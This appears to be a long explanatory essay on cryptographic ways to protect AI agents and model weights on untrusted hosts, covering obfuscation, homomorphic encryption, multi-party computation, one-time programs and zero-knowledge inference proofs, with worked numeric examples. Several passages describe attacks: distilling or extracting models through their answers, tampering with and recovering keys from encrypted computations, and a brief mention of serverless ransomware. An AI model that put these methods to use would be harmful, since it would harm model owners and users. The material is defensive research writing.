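Even a perfect virtual black box would return outputs, and Suegami notes that anyone who has an obfuscated program can run it on any input. The camera seller could find the buyer's €500 limit with the same ten offers as before, without having to reset the agent. Obfuscation protects programs that keep no state, so the agent's count of offers would have to be stored somewhere the seller controls.

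Barak and colleagues point out that a function is trivial to obfuscate if someone can learn it exactly from queries. A copy built from the answers is a perfect obfuscation because it contains nothing beyond those answers. The agent's price limit can be learned this way, so obfuscating it achieves nothing.

A language model is much harder to learn exactly, but an approximate copy can be valuable. The usual way to make one is distillation, which means training another model to imitate the original's answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with its R1 model. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1, which is about 20 times larger. The same small model reached only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error,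 without R1's answers.

Companies that sell access to a model can at least watch for this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A developer who has handed over an obfuscated model can't see the host's questions or cut off his access. If the host's server produces 10,000 tokens a second, he could collect 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each in less than five days.

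The host also has a complete working model from the start and can duplicate the file. He might still want to distil it into a copy with readable weights, which would run faster and which he could modify.

Answers can also reveal some of the weights. In 2024, researchers recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using details about token probabilities that the public interface exposed. OpenAI then changed the interface. An owner can't change an obfuscated program that is already on someone else's machine, so she should limit its output to text before she sends it out.

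Barak and colleagues suggest a partial defence. The owner would give each customer a version that behaves slightly differently, obfuscated so that the customer cannot easily remove the difference. If a copy turns up elsewhere, this watermark identifies the customer who leaked it. The watermark may not survive distillation, since the new model learns only from the answers that the host chooses to train it on.

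The owner could instead write the program to answer only inputs she has signed. The camera buyer would sign three of the seller's offers and refuse the rest. The agent would not need to remember anything, as long as it derived its random choices from the input. Suegami describes a similar design, in which the obfuscated program first checks that a blockchain has approved its input. The buyer would no longer need an enclave, but she would have to stay online while her agent bargained, or trust someone else to sign for her.

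## Computing on encrypted data

An obfuscated program gives the host readable answers, which he can use to work out its secrets. In 1998 the cryptographers Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin proposed a way to hide the answers too. The owner encrypts a function, and the host evaluates it on his own input and returns a result that only the owner can decrypt. Sander and Tschudin showed that a program computing a polynomial could keep its computation secret from its host without tamper-resistant hardware, which most people at the time believed was necessary.

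### An encrypted polynomial

Suppose the buyer's agent gives each camera a score of 2*x* + 3, where *x* is the length of the guarantee in years, and she wants to hide how much a guarantee is worth to her. She needs an additively homomorphic encryption scheme, which lets anyone add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Pascal Paillier published a convenient one in 1999. The public key *n* is the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a number *m*, the buyer picks a random *r* and computes

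E(*m*) = (1 + *n*·*m*)·*r*^*n* (mod *n*²)

Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them, so raising a ciphertext to the power *x* multiplies the number inside by *x*. With the primes 5 and 7, *n* is 35 and *n*² is 1,225. (A real *n* has more than 600 digits.)

1. The buyer encrypts 2 with *r* = 2, which gives 53, and 3 with *r* = 3, which gives 642. She sends both ciphertexts to the seller.
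2. The seller offers a four-year guarantee. He computes 53^4 × 642 (mod 1,225) = 202 and returns it.
3. The buyer computes 202^12 (mod 1,225) = 946. She subtracts 1 and divides by 35 to get 27, then multiplies by 3 to get 81. Dividing 81 by 35 leaves a remainder of 11, which is the score, 2·4 + 3.

The numbers 12 and 3 in the last step come from the secret primes. The seller has seen only 53, 642 and 202. The method also works for higher powers, because he knows *x* and can calculate *x*² himself before using it as an exponent.

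The formula stays secret only as long as the scores do. If the seller learned the scores for two different guarantees, he could work out both of her numbers. The scheme also can't multiply two encrypted numbers, which an agent needs to do if it combines one secret result with another.

### Noise and bootstrapping

An encryption scheme that can add and multiply encrypted bits can run any program on them, because those two operations are enough to build every logic gate. Cryptographers suggested this kind of scheme, called fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), in 1978, but nobody found a secure one until Craig Gentry did in 2009. His article *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* explains the idea with a simpler scheme that uses only whole numbers.

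The secret key is an odd number *p*. To encrypt a bit, the owner picks a small random number, called the noise, that is even for 0 and odd for 1, and adds a random multiple of *p* to it. To decrypt, she finds how far the ciphertext is from the nearest multiple of *p* and checks whether that distance is even or odd.

With *p* = 101, both 712 (7·101 + 5) and 407 (4·101 + 3) are encryptions of 1. Their product, 289,784, is 15 more than a multiple of 101. Since 15 is odd, the product decrypts correctly to 1, but the noise has grown from 5 and 3 to 15. Multiplying by 712 again raises the noise to 75, so the nearest multiple of 101 is now 26 above the result. Since 26 is even, the result decrypts to 0 instead of 1.

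Gentry's solution, bootstrapping, removes the noise before it grows too large. He compares the problem to that of a jeweller's workers, who assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes whose gloves stiffen after a minute. A worker can then put the box inside a new one that also contains the old box's key, unlock the old box there, and keep working with the new gloves.

In the encrypted version, the owner gives the host an encrypted copy of her secret key. The host uses it to run the decryption algorithm on the noisy ciphertext under encryption. This removes the old noise and produces a new encryption of the same bit. The new ciphertext's noise comes only from running the decryption algorithm, however long the earlier computation was. If that noise is low enough to allow at least one more operation, the host can repeat the process and keep computing indefinitely. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static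 Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, note that this relies on circular security, the assumption that it is safe to publish a key encrypted under itself.

Encrypted programs can't take shortcuts. The host has to process all of the data, because skipping any of it would reveal that the skipped part didn't affect the answer. The owner also has to fix the length of the output in advance. An encrypted shopping agent couldn't stop when it found a good camera, because the host would see it stop.

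### How fast language models run under encryption

Most recent work on running language models on encrypted data uses a fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) scheme called CKKS, which encrypts long lists of approximate numbers. CKKS can add and multiply these lists and shift their entries, but it can't directly compute the exponentials, divisions and square roots in a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Programmers replace those functions with polynomials, each accurate only over a certain range of inputs.

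Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, measured the ranges on sample text and widened them by a safety factor of 1.2. Their polynomials raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 12.67 to 12.79. The increase is small, but the test covered only 1,016 tokens and ran the polynomials without encryption. The draft leaves the encrypted model's perplexity blank.

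An agent's opponent might also choose inputs that push the model outside those ranges, where the polynomials can be badly wrong. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) leaves robustness to such inputs for future work.

The fastest Llama result in the table comes from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose software automatically divides the work among several GPUs. Llama-3-8B has about eight billion weights, GPT-2 small about 124 million, and BERT-Base, an older model that classifies text, about 110 million.

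| Study | Model | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Process 128 tokens | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Process 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Process 128 tokens | Eight B200s | 43 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Process 128 tokens | One B200 | 241 s |
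| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Process 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 s |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base | Process 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 4.94 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | Generate one further token | One H100 | 544 s |

Without encryption, one B200 processes the Llama prompt in about 0.02 seconds, so encryption makes it roughly 12,000 times slower. The worst slowdown measured for an enclave was a little over a third. Memory is also a problem, because Llama's weights would take up 112 terabytes in the form CKKS needs. Jayashankar and colleagues compressed them to 982 gigabytes.

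These speeds are improving quickly. A 2025 system called THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on one A100, an older GPU. You et al. ran THOR's program on the same type of GPU in 24.6 seconds.

In most systems, once the server has processed the prompt, the user's computer has to decrypt the model's output, choose the next token, encrypt it and send it back. Kanpak and Unat built the first system that generates the whole answer on a GPU server under CKKS, so the user can go offline. It needs 77 minutes to process the prompt, and a 100-token answer from GPT-2 small would take at least another 15 hours.

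Faster bootstrapping could greatly reduce this time. Each token required 1,072 bootstraps of 368 milliseconds, which took 395 of the 544 seconds. Jayashankar and colleagues bootstrap in 19.5 milliseconds on one H100, and *TUTTI* (2026) reports less than 3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. At 19.5 milliseconds per bootstrap, a token would take about three minutes, although the two systems use different settings. That would still be too slow for a conversation, but Jayashankar and colleagues suggest using encrypted computation for jobs that can wait, such as a hospital's analysis of genetic data or a law firm's search through a client's documents.

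In every system in the table, the server holds the model's weights unencrypted. This suits a user who wants to hide prompts from an AI company, but not a developer who wants to hide weights from a customer. The developer could encrypt the weights too, but multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

### Dividing the secret among several hosts

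Secure multi-party computation (MPC) avoids most of this overhead by dividing the work among hosts that each see only part of the data. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes the usual approach, which splits both the input and the model into secret shares.

For example, the buyer could split her €500 limit into 813 and 687, which add up to 500 if everyone discards the thousands. Either number alone looks random. Two hosts can add secret numbers by each adding the shares they hold, but to multiply or compare secret numbers they have to exchange messages, so the network between them often limits the speed.

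*From Models to Services* (2026) credits *PUMA* (2023) with the first test of MPC on a model with seven billion weights. Three parties took about five minutes to generate each token. Smaller models are much faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) ran BERT-large, which is about three times the size of BERT-Base, in about three seconds using two servers with one GPU each. That time excludes generating the roughly 37 gigabytes of keys needed before each run. The drug-prediction system took less than 10 milliseconds per prediction when it processed candidates in large batches.

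MPC can hide the weights as well as the prompt, but only if the hosts don't collude. If they combine their shares, they can recover everything, even years later, and the owner may never find out. PUMA also assumes that all three parties follow the protocol. The camera seller could run one server while the buyer's bank ran the other, but he could not be trusted to run both.

### Who decrypts the agent's answer?

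An agent running under FHE has trouble acting on the host's machine because its outputs are encrypted. Suppose the camera buyer's agent decides to accept €420. The seller can't read its encrypted "yes", so he doesn't know he has made a sale. The agent can't sign a usable order either, because the signature would also be encrypted.

The simplest solution is for the seller to return each answer to the buyer, who decrypts it and replies. This works well if the agent only has to compare offers and report the best one. If the agent has to bargain, however, the buyer must stay online, which she sent the agent to avoid.

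The buyer could instead ask a third party to help. In 2001 Joy Algesheimer, Christian Cachin, Jan Camenisch and Günter Karjoth designed a method in which the third party sees neither the program nor its answer. The buyer scrambles her program into an encrypted circuit. Each bit of the seller's offer has two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1, and the circuit needs the one that matches the bit. The buyer encrypts all the strings so that only the third party can decrypt them.

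The seller picks the encrypted strings that match his offer and sends them to the third party, which returns them decrypted. He feeds them into the circuit and gets a readable "yes" or "no". The third party sees only random strings, so it doesn't learn the buyer's limit, but she has to trust it to decrypt only one string for each bit. If it decrypted both, the seller could try every possible price. MPC offers a similar solution, since the hosts can agree to combine only their shares of the final answer.

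The buyer would not need a third party if she could give the seller a key that decrypts only approved results. An ordinary FHE key would not work, because it would also decrypt her limit. By 2010, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* had proposed running an entire AI under encryption and decrypting its output only if the output passed an automatic check.

Functional encryption, the intermediate step in Jain, Lin and Sahai's obfuscation, provides keys of this kind. The buyer's circuit would compare an offer with her limit and output "yes" or "no". In *Compact Pseudorandom Functional Encryption from Evasive LWE*, Agrawal, Kumari and Yamada built a lattice version for circuits whose outputs look random. A "yes" or "no" doesn't look random, so the buyer would need an extra step. The scheme also relies on evasive LWE, the kind of assumption that makes Diamond iO's security uncertain.

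In May 2026 PSE announced a four-part series by Suegami, Bottazzi and Pia Park, who work on the Machina iO obfuscation project, about circuit-specific decryption keys for FHE. Such a key could decrypt the result of a particular circuit without exposing other data encrypted under the same FHE key. A practical version is still some time away. The hidden circuit would need to check a proof that the host had computed correctly, and PSE's 2026 roadmap planned for work on that check to start only in the fourth quarter and continue into 2027.

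Even a perfect circuit-specific key would not restrict how often the seller could use it, so he could still find the limit with ten offers. The third party in the 2001 design can prevent this by refusing to help a second time.

### Proving that the host computed the right thing

FHE hides data from the host but doesn't ensure that the host runs the right program. In the Paillier example, the seller can multiply his result of 202 by 36, which is a valid encryption of 1. The result, 1,147, decrypts to 12 instead of 11, so he has added a point to his score without being able to read it. An AI company could likewise run a smaller, cheaper model on an encrypted prompt. Zama's *Verifiable FHE Bootstrapping using SNARKs* and the Cerium paper both state that FHE alone doesn't guarantee a correct computation.

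A dishonest host can also threaten secrecy. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* warns that he can recover the key by sending altered ciphertexts and watching how the owner responds. Suppose that in Gentry's simplified scheme the key *p* is 101, and the seller sends the buyer the number 50 as if it were a ciphertext. It decrypts to 0. He then sends 52, which is 49 below 101 and decrypts to 1. If her replies reveal those two bits, he knows that *p* is between 100 and 104, and since it must be odd, it is either 101 or 103. To find out which, he sends 51. It decrypts to 0 if *p* is 101 and to 1 if *p* is 103. For a longer key, he can find the right range by repeated halving, as he did with the price limit.

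The owner can prevent both kinds of cheating by refusing to decrypt anything without a proof of correct computation. This is usually a SNARK, a short proof that takes much less time to check than repeating the computation would. Producing the proof is slow. *Northstar* (2026) reports that an earlier scheme took nearly half an hour to prove one bootstrapping operation in TFHE, another type of FHE. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 5,890 CKKS bootstraps to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B. At half an hour each, the proofs would take about four months on one machine, and probably longer because a CKKS bootstrap handles far more data than a TFHE one.

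Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a transformer's arithmetic, is easier to prove correct. Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang (2026), in *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data*, produced proofs of 183 to 250 kilobytes. For large enough matrices, encryption and checking take the owner less time than doing the multiplication herself, and the host produces the proof in seconds.

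Bootstrapping remains the harder part. In *Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding*, Deo and Tremblay Thibault (2026) try to reduce the computation it requires by combining many steps into one proof, but they still lack a hash function that suits this kind of arithmetic. In *Laminate*, Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues (2025) design short proofs for encrypted computations that process many values at once, as CKKS does.

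## Programs that can be run only once

Neither obfuscation nor encryption restricts how often a host can run a program. The camera seller can therefore still find the €500 limit by trying ten offers, unless someone outside his control stops him.

Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila (2012), in *Quantum one-time programs*, explain why software alone cannot limit how many times it is run. Anyone can copy software and run the copy, and assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve does not prevent this. If a program deletes itself after one run or records on the disk that it has run, whoever runs it can restore the earlier file or disk. A program can be limited to one run only if part of it cannot be copied, such as special hardware or a quantum state.

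### One-time memories

*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) defines a one-time program for a function *f* as one that lets its holder compute *f*(*x*) for a single input *x* of their choice. No efficient attacker can learn more about *f* than that answer reveals. The formal definition resembles that of a virtual black box, except that the simulator may query the function only once.

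The hardware is a one-time memory, a small device that holds two keys, *k*0 and *k*1, and a bit initially set to 0. When the user asks for one of the keys, the device checks that the bit is 0, changes it to 1 and returns the key. It returns an error for every later request and never reads the other key.

The owner must trust that keys the device never reads do not leak, and that nobody can change the bit back. A leak of the requested key does not matter, because the user is about to receive it anyway. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this with a shielded processor that runs the whole program and counts the runs. Such a processor uses its secret key at every step, so a leak at any step can expose everything. But the one-time memory depends entirely on that one bit changing. If someone found a way to make the device ignore a write, as the DDRop attack does to a server's memory, the device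 would release both keys.

### A garbled AND gate

The rest of the one-time program is ordinary software, built using garbled circuits, a method Andrew Yao developed in the 1980s. Suppose the buyer's agent accepts an offer only if the camera is new (*a* = 1) and has a two-year guarantee (*b* = 1). This rule is a single AND gate, and the buyer wants to hide it from the seller.

She picks two random keys for each input, *A*0 and *A*1 for the camera's condition and *B*0 and *B*1 for the guarantee. She then encrypts each possible answer with the matching pair of keys:

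| *a* | *b* | Answer | What she encrypts it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | *A*0 and *B*0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | *A*0 and *B*1 |
| 1 | 0 | No | *A*1 and *B*0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | *A*1 and *B*1 |

She shuffles the four encrypted answers and sends them to the seller with two one-time memories, one holding *A*0 and *A*1 and the other *B*0 and *B*1. If he has a new camera with a one-year guarantee, he retrieves *A*1 and *B*0. That pair opens only one of the four entries, which reads "no". The second memory will not release *B*1 after it has released *B*0. If it did, he could open a second entry and learn that a two-year guarantee would have changed her answer.

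In a larger circuit, most entries contain a key for the next gate instead of an answer. The seller gets one key for each wire and doesn't know whether it stands for 0 or 1. Only the inputs need memories. A price from 0 to 1,023 has ten bits, so the buyer sends ten memories, and the seller offers €500 by asking them for the keys to 0111110100. He learns whether she would pay €500 but cannot then ask about €501. To allow three offers, she sends three separately garbled programs with 30 memories in total, and resetting the software no longer gets him a fourth offer.

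A cheating seller could study the garbled circuit and his first few keys before choosing the rest of his input, and the usual security proof doesn't cover this. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore have each memory release a random bit along with whichever key the seller requests. He needs all these bits to unscramble the answer, so he must choose his whole input before he learns anything about the result.

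The hardware does very little work, but the size of the software grows with the length of the program's longest possible run. A language model with seven billion weights needs trillions of gates to produce one token. At four 16-byte entries per gate, a trillion gates would fill 64 terabytes, and the owner would have to send a new file for every run. The method is much better suited to small tasks, such as letting an agent sign exactly one order without holding a signing key that the host might steal.

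### Lockboxes in phones and clouds

In a 2022 blog post, also called *One-Time Programs*, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had built the necessary memory devices. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes in existing hardware.

*One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019) runs the program in a protected mode of the processor and keeps a "used" flag in a separate security chip, where only that program can access it. The program won't start if the flag is set. It can also load the owner's data into memory one record at a time, so if there are 100 records, an attacker who chills and reads the memory chips gets only one record and can't try again. This design is far simpler than a garbled circuit, but the owner has to trust the processor with the whole program.

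*One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware* (Eldridge, Goel, Green and colleagues, 2022) uses another substitute, found in phones and cloud backup services, that Apple calls a counter lockbox. A lockbox stores a key under a password, counts wrong guesses and erases the key after too many. Phones use lockboxes to protect data behind a short passcode.

The buyer could imitate a one-time memory with two lockboxes that each allow one guess. She puts *k*0 in one under the password "0" and *k*1 in the other under the password "1", then shuffles them. An honest seller who wants *k*0 tries "0" on both. The lockbox holding *k*0 opens, and the other erases its key.

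A cheating seller tries "0" on the first lockbox only. Half the time, that lockbox holds *k*0 and opens. He then knows the other holds *k*1, so he tries "1" on it and gets both keys. The other half, his guess is wrong and erases *k*1, which leaves him with only *k*0.

More lockboxes make cheating harder. The buyer splits *k*0 into *ℓ* pieces, all of which are necessary to rebuild it, and does the same with *k*1. She puts each piece in its own lockbox and shuffles all 2*ℓ*. To get both keys, the seller must guess every password correctly, and his chance of doing so is

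*ℓ*! · *ℓ*! / (2*ℓ*)!

This probability is 1/2 for a single pair and about 1 in 10^23 for 40 pairs. The buyer's ten-bit price would need 800 lockboxes, at 80 per bit.

For longer inputs, Eldridge and colleagues reduce the number of lockboxes by letting a cheater get both keys for a few bits. They first encode the input with an error-correcting code, which turns it into a longer string. Any two valid strings differ in many places, so a few extra keys are not enough to switch from one input to another. A 192-bit input needs 7,224 lockboxes, about 38 per bit, to keep the chance that cheating succeeds below 1 in 2^50.

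Recent iPhones and iPads appear to support up to 1,024 lockboxes each, so a single run on a 192-bit input would use up eight tablets at about $300 each. Developers can reach these lockboxes only after removing Apple's software restrictions. Apple's and Google's cloud services offer one lockbox per account, so the owner would have to open thousands of accounts. Apple's service allows ten guesses, so the owner would also have to use up nine on each Apple account before handing it over. Signal's service needs a phone number for each lockbox and runs on Intel's SGX, so it is exposed to the attacks on that enclave.

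Eldridge and colleagues accept that these costs limit the method's use for now. They also warn companies about offering lockboxes too freely, because criminals could use them to build ransomware that runs without a server and releases the decryption key only when given proof of payment on a blockchain.

### Measure, undo and ask again

Quantum states seem to offer an alternative to trusted hardware, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and measuring one usually changes it. An owner could send a program with a quantum token that the user consumes by running the program.

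Broadbent and colleagues showed that this fails for any deterministic program, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same input. Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited*, describe the attack. For the camera seller, it would work like this:

1. He runs the agent on an offer of €512 on a quantum computer, without measuring anything yet.
2. He measures only the answer. The agent always refuses €512, so the result was certain in advance, and measuring it leaves the quantum state as it was.
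3. He runs the computation backwards, which is possible because quantum operations are reversible until someone measures the result. This restores the token.
4. He offers €256 and repeats the process.

Ten rounds reveal the buyer's limit and leave the token unused. Small errors in the program make little difference, because measuring an almost certain answer disturbs the state only slightly.

### Tokens for programs with random outputs

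A program that gives unpredictable answers can resist this attack. *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (Gunn and Movassagh, 2025) proposes one-time tokens for such programs and gives generative AI models as an example. A developer who wants to charge for each query currently has to run a server and communicate with every user, because someone who receives an obfuscated copy can use it without limit. With one-time tokens, the developer could sell individual queries that customers run offline.

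Their construction has four steps:

1. The owner secretly picks a set of bit strings, *A*, and prepares a quantum state that combines all of them equally. She prepares one such state for each bit of the input.
2. She writes a program that takes an input *x* and a signature *z*. If *z* is a valid signature on *x*, the program returns *f*(*x*; H(*x*, *z*)), where the hash H(*x*, *z*) supplies the random choices. Otherwise it returns nothing. She obfuscates this program and publishes it.
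3. The user signs each bit of his input by measuring one of the states. For a 0, he measures it in the ordinary way and gets a random string from *A*. For a 1, he measures it in a different way and gets a string from a matching set, *A*⊥. Either measurement destroys the information he would need for the other.
4. He gives the input and the signature to the obfuscated program on an ordinary computer.

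In a small example, *A* could contain 0000, 1000, 0100 and 1100. *A*⊥ contains the strings that share an even number of 1s with every string in *A*, which are 0000, 0010, 0001 and 0011. A user might sign a 0 with 1100 or a 1 with 0011. The program rejects 0000 because it belongs to both sets. In practice the strings are long enough that a user almost never gets the all-zero string.

The user could try to leave the signature unmeasured, read only the program's answer and then undo everything. But the answer depends on the signature through the hash, so if there are enough possible answers, reading one has nearly the same effect as measuring the input and the signature, which uses up the token.

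Gunn and Movassagh measure the randomness of a program's output by its min-entropy. An output has *τ* bits of min-entropy if no single answer has a probability above 2^−*τ*. For an attacker who makes *q* queries, the error term in their proof is on the order of *q*³/2^*τ*, which is about one in 340 billion for a billion queries and 128 bits of min-entropy. A yes-or-no answer has at most 1 bit, so the proof guarantees no protection for it.

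The theorem requires the output to have high min-entropy for every input, and language models don't meet this requirement. A model asked for the capital of France will nearly always give the same answer. The owner could meet the requirement by adding random digits to each reply, but this would not help, because the theorem assumes that the user measures the whole answer, and a cheating user can choose to measure just the useful part. In *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs*, Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that whenever the input determines some fact about the output, an attacker can extract that fact for many inputs. If the buyer's agent words its replies randomly but always accepts €500 and refuses €501, the seller can measure just whether it accepts, and do so for many prices.

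Gupte and colleagues had independently designed almost the same scheme, and their 2025 paper describes its security more exactly. They compare the token to an imaginary service that answers one query at a time and accepts another only if the user has undone the last one and kept nothing from it. They also found functions that look highly random after one query but whose tokens leak the entire function.

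According to a 2026 paper, no general method can give every program the strongest protection available to it. Some programs ignore their input, so the owner could protect them perfectly by sending a single random output. Others give outputs that reveal the input, so the owner can't choose an output in advance. The best method would have to treat these two kinds of program differently, but under standard assumptions no efficient method can always tell them apart.

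The quantum part of Gunn and Movassagh's design is small and doesn't grow with the program. They suggest that a small, noisy quantum device might be enough for a demonstration. The obfuscated part is a much greater obstacle, because it must contain the whole model, and current obfuscators can handle only tiny circuits.

### One-time memories made of qubits

In *Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model*, Stambler (2026) instead assumes that the attacker's quantum computer can perform only a limited number of steps in a row before errors build up. This limit could protect deterministic programs too, because undoing a long computation would exceed it.

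The sender writes random strings into groups of qubits, the quantum version of bits. Each group uses one of two encodings, and the sender doesn't say which. A receiver who wants the first message measures every group in the way that suits the first encoding, which gives the right strings for about half the groups and noise for the others. A small obfuscated program checks only the groups that should be right, without revealing which they are, and releases the key to the first message. Another program does the same for the second message.

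Stambler proves that the receiver cannot reliably read both strings. If a measurement identifies an *m*-bit string in one encoding with probability 1 − *ε*, the chance of guessing a string in the other encoding is at most 1/2^*m* plus an error of order *ε*^(1/4). The design needs only single qubits and a simple form of obfuscation. Combined with a garbled circuit, these memories would give one-time programs without trusted hardware. However, the security proof covers only attackers who query the hash function with classical inputs, and security against quantum queries is still a conjecture.

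### Query-limited programs

All these programs keep no memory between runs, but an agent that bargains has to remember earlier offers. An owner could sell ten tokens for ten turns of a conversation, but the user might copy the conversation after the third turn and continue it in two different ways.

*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, September 2026) extends quantum tokens to programs with memory. It uses one-shot signatures, a kind of quantum token with a serial number. Anyone can make such a token and sign one message with it, but even its maker can't produce two tokens with the same serial number.

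The owner first signs the agent's starting state together with the serial number of the first token. Each turn then works as follows:

1. The user makes the token for the next turn and notes its serial number.
2. He combines his message with the agent's encrypted state, the signature on that state and the new serial number, and signs all of this with the current token.
3. The obfuscated program checks both signatures. It then produces a reply and a new encrypted state, and signs that state together with the new serial number.

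If the user restores an earlier state, that state's signature refers to a token he has already used. To fork the conversation, he would have to sign two different messages with one token or forge the program's signature. The design therefore blocks rollback and cloning without a ledger, a counter or any other machine.

The owner can store a limit in the agent's state, such as 100 turns or a total budget, and the initial token barely grows as the limit rises. A user can pass the remaining turns to someone else through ordinary messages. In a pay-per-use version, the user runs the program as often as he likes and then requests a signed statement of the total cost. The program stops working after it produces the statement.

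But the user can still undo his latest turn if he has kept no unpredictable information from it. The seller could therefore ask about €512, measure the refusal, undo the turn and ask about €256. Undoing the turn would also return the agent's count of offers to its previous value.

The security proof also relies on an idealised oracle, a program that anyone can query, even with quantum inputs, but nobody can inspect. In practice, obfuscation would have to replace the oracle, and Liu and colleagues leave a construction without it to future work. Without the oracle, the full guarantee cannot hold for every program, because the impossibility results in Gupte and colleagues' 2025 paper apply here too.

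A real device would also need to keep the current token intact between turns, perhaps for days. *Cryptography without Long-Term Quantum Memory and Global Entanglement* (2025) tries to avoid this storage. Liu and colleagues point out that a related design by Stambler needs an oracle that measures every query it receives, which again requires an assumption about hardware.

### What the owner must trust

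| Method | What the owner must trust | How close it is to use |
|---|---|---|
| One-time memories | The maker of the memories, and that unread keys do not leak | No known device in 2022 |
| Protected processor with a "used" flag | The processor and the security chip | Design for existing computers in 2019 |
| Counter lockboxes | The company that runs or makes the lockboxes | Hardware exists, but one run can need thousands of lockboxes |
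| Gunn and Movassagh's tokens | The obfuscation, and that every answer is unpredictable | Theory, with a small demonstration perhaps possible |
| Stambler's quantum memories | The simple obfuscation, and that attackers have limited quantum computers | Theory, with part of the security conjectured |
| Query-limited programs | The obfuscation and the one-shot signatures | Theory, with an idealised oracle |

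The camera buyer's price limit is fixed, so neither the tokens for random outputs nor the query-limited programs would protect it from a seller with a good quantum computer. Lockboxes could protect it today, but she would need 800 for each offer she allows. Her key server, which releases the limit to only one copy of the agent, is much cheaper, but it has to be online when the agent starts, and she has to trust the seller's enclave.

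## Checking outputs when the internals are hidden

Sealing a program hides it from honest outsiders as well as from its host. When the bank receives an order for a €490 camera, it cannot look inside the buyer's agent to see how the order came about. It can still ask whether the order came from that agent, whether the seller's server ran the agent correctly, and whether €490 is a good price.

An AI company can fail its customers in three ways. It might secretly answer with a smaller model than the one it advertises. It might use the right model but leave out half the conversation to save computing time. Or it might do everything it promised and the model's answer might still be wrong. The available checks cover different failures.

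| Method | Did the output come from the stated program? | Did the program run correctly? | Is the answer good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature from an attested enclave | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Yes, if the hardware is sound | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes | No |
| Running the program again | Yes, for the runs repeated | Yes, for the runs repeated | No |
| Answer that carries its own proof | No | No | Yes, on the point the proof covers |
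| Tests on a model inside an enclave | Shows which model took the tests | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Only on average, on those tests |

A signed attestation report that includes a hash of the program's input and output is the evidence with the least overhead, but the verifier has to trust the hardware to run the program correctly. A host could use DDRop to make the memory ignore a write and so cause a genuine program to sign a wrong answer. VET's notarised transcripts show even less, since they prove which server sent a reply but not which model generated it.

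### Proving an inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier does not have to trust the hardware. The provider proves that a particular model produced this output from this prompt, without revealing the model's weights. It does so in four steps:

1. The provider commits to the weights by publishing the top value of a hash tree built from them.
2. It turns the inference into equations between whole numbers. Addition and multiplication translate directly. To show that 17 divided by 5 rounds down to 3, the provider supplies the remainder, 2, and the equations require that 17 = 5·3 + 2 and that the remainder is between 0 and 4. For functions such as exponentials, Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, uses tables with 65,536 entries, and the provider proves that each value it used is in the table.
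3. It runs the model, records the intermediate values and proves that they satisfy every equation.
4. The customer checks the proof against the published value, the prompt and the output, without needing the weights.

*ZKTorch* (2025) describes a compiler that converts a model into small provable blocks, so programmers don't have to write the equations by hand. The compiler supports 61 common types of layer.

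Checking every equation would take as long as running the model, so the verifier checks random combinations of them. Suppose the provider multiplies a matrix *A*, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by a matrix *B*, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). It claims that the product *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), though the last number should be 50. The verifier picks a random vector *r*, say (1, 2), and computes

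*A*·(*B*·*r*) = (63, 143), but *C*·*r* = (63, 145)

To check a claim that *C* is the product of matrices *A* and *B*, a verifier can pick a random vector *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If they differ, the product is wrong. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this check takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion. If the entries of *r* are random modulo a prime *p*, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/*p*.

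The provider must fix its answer before it learns *r*. It usually has no verifier to talk to, so it derives *r* by hashing everything it has committed to so far. Many systems, including the one in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), use a more elaborate version of this check called sumcheck, in which the verifier does not need the matrices either.

Arithmetic modulo a prime also creates a way to cheat. Modulo 101, 4 and 105 are equal, so a provider might satisfy an equation with the wrong value. Sable uses a prime of about two billion because small numbers are fast to process, but sums inside a large model can approach that size. Solberg proves a limit on every value so that none can wrap around.

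### How large a model anyone can prove

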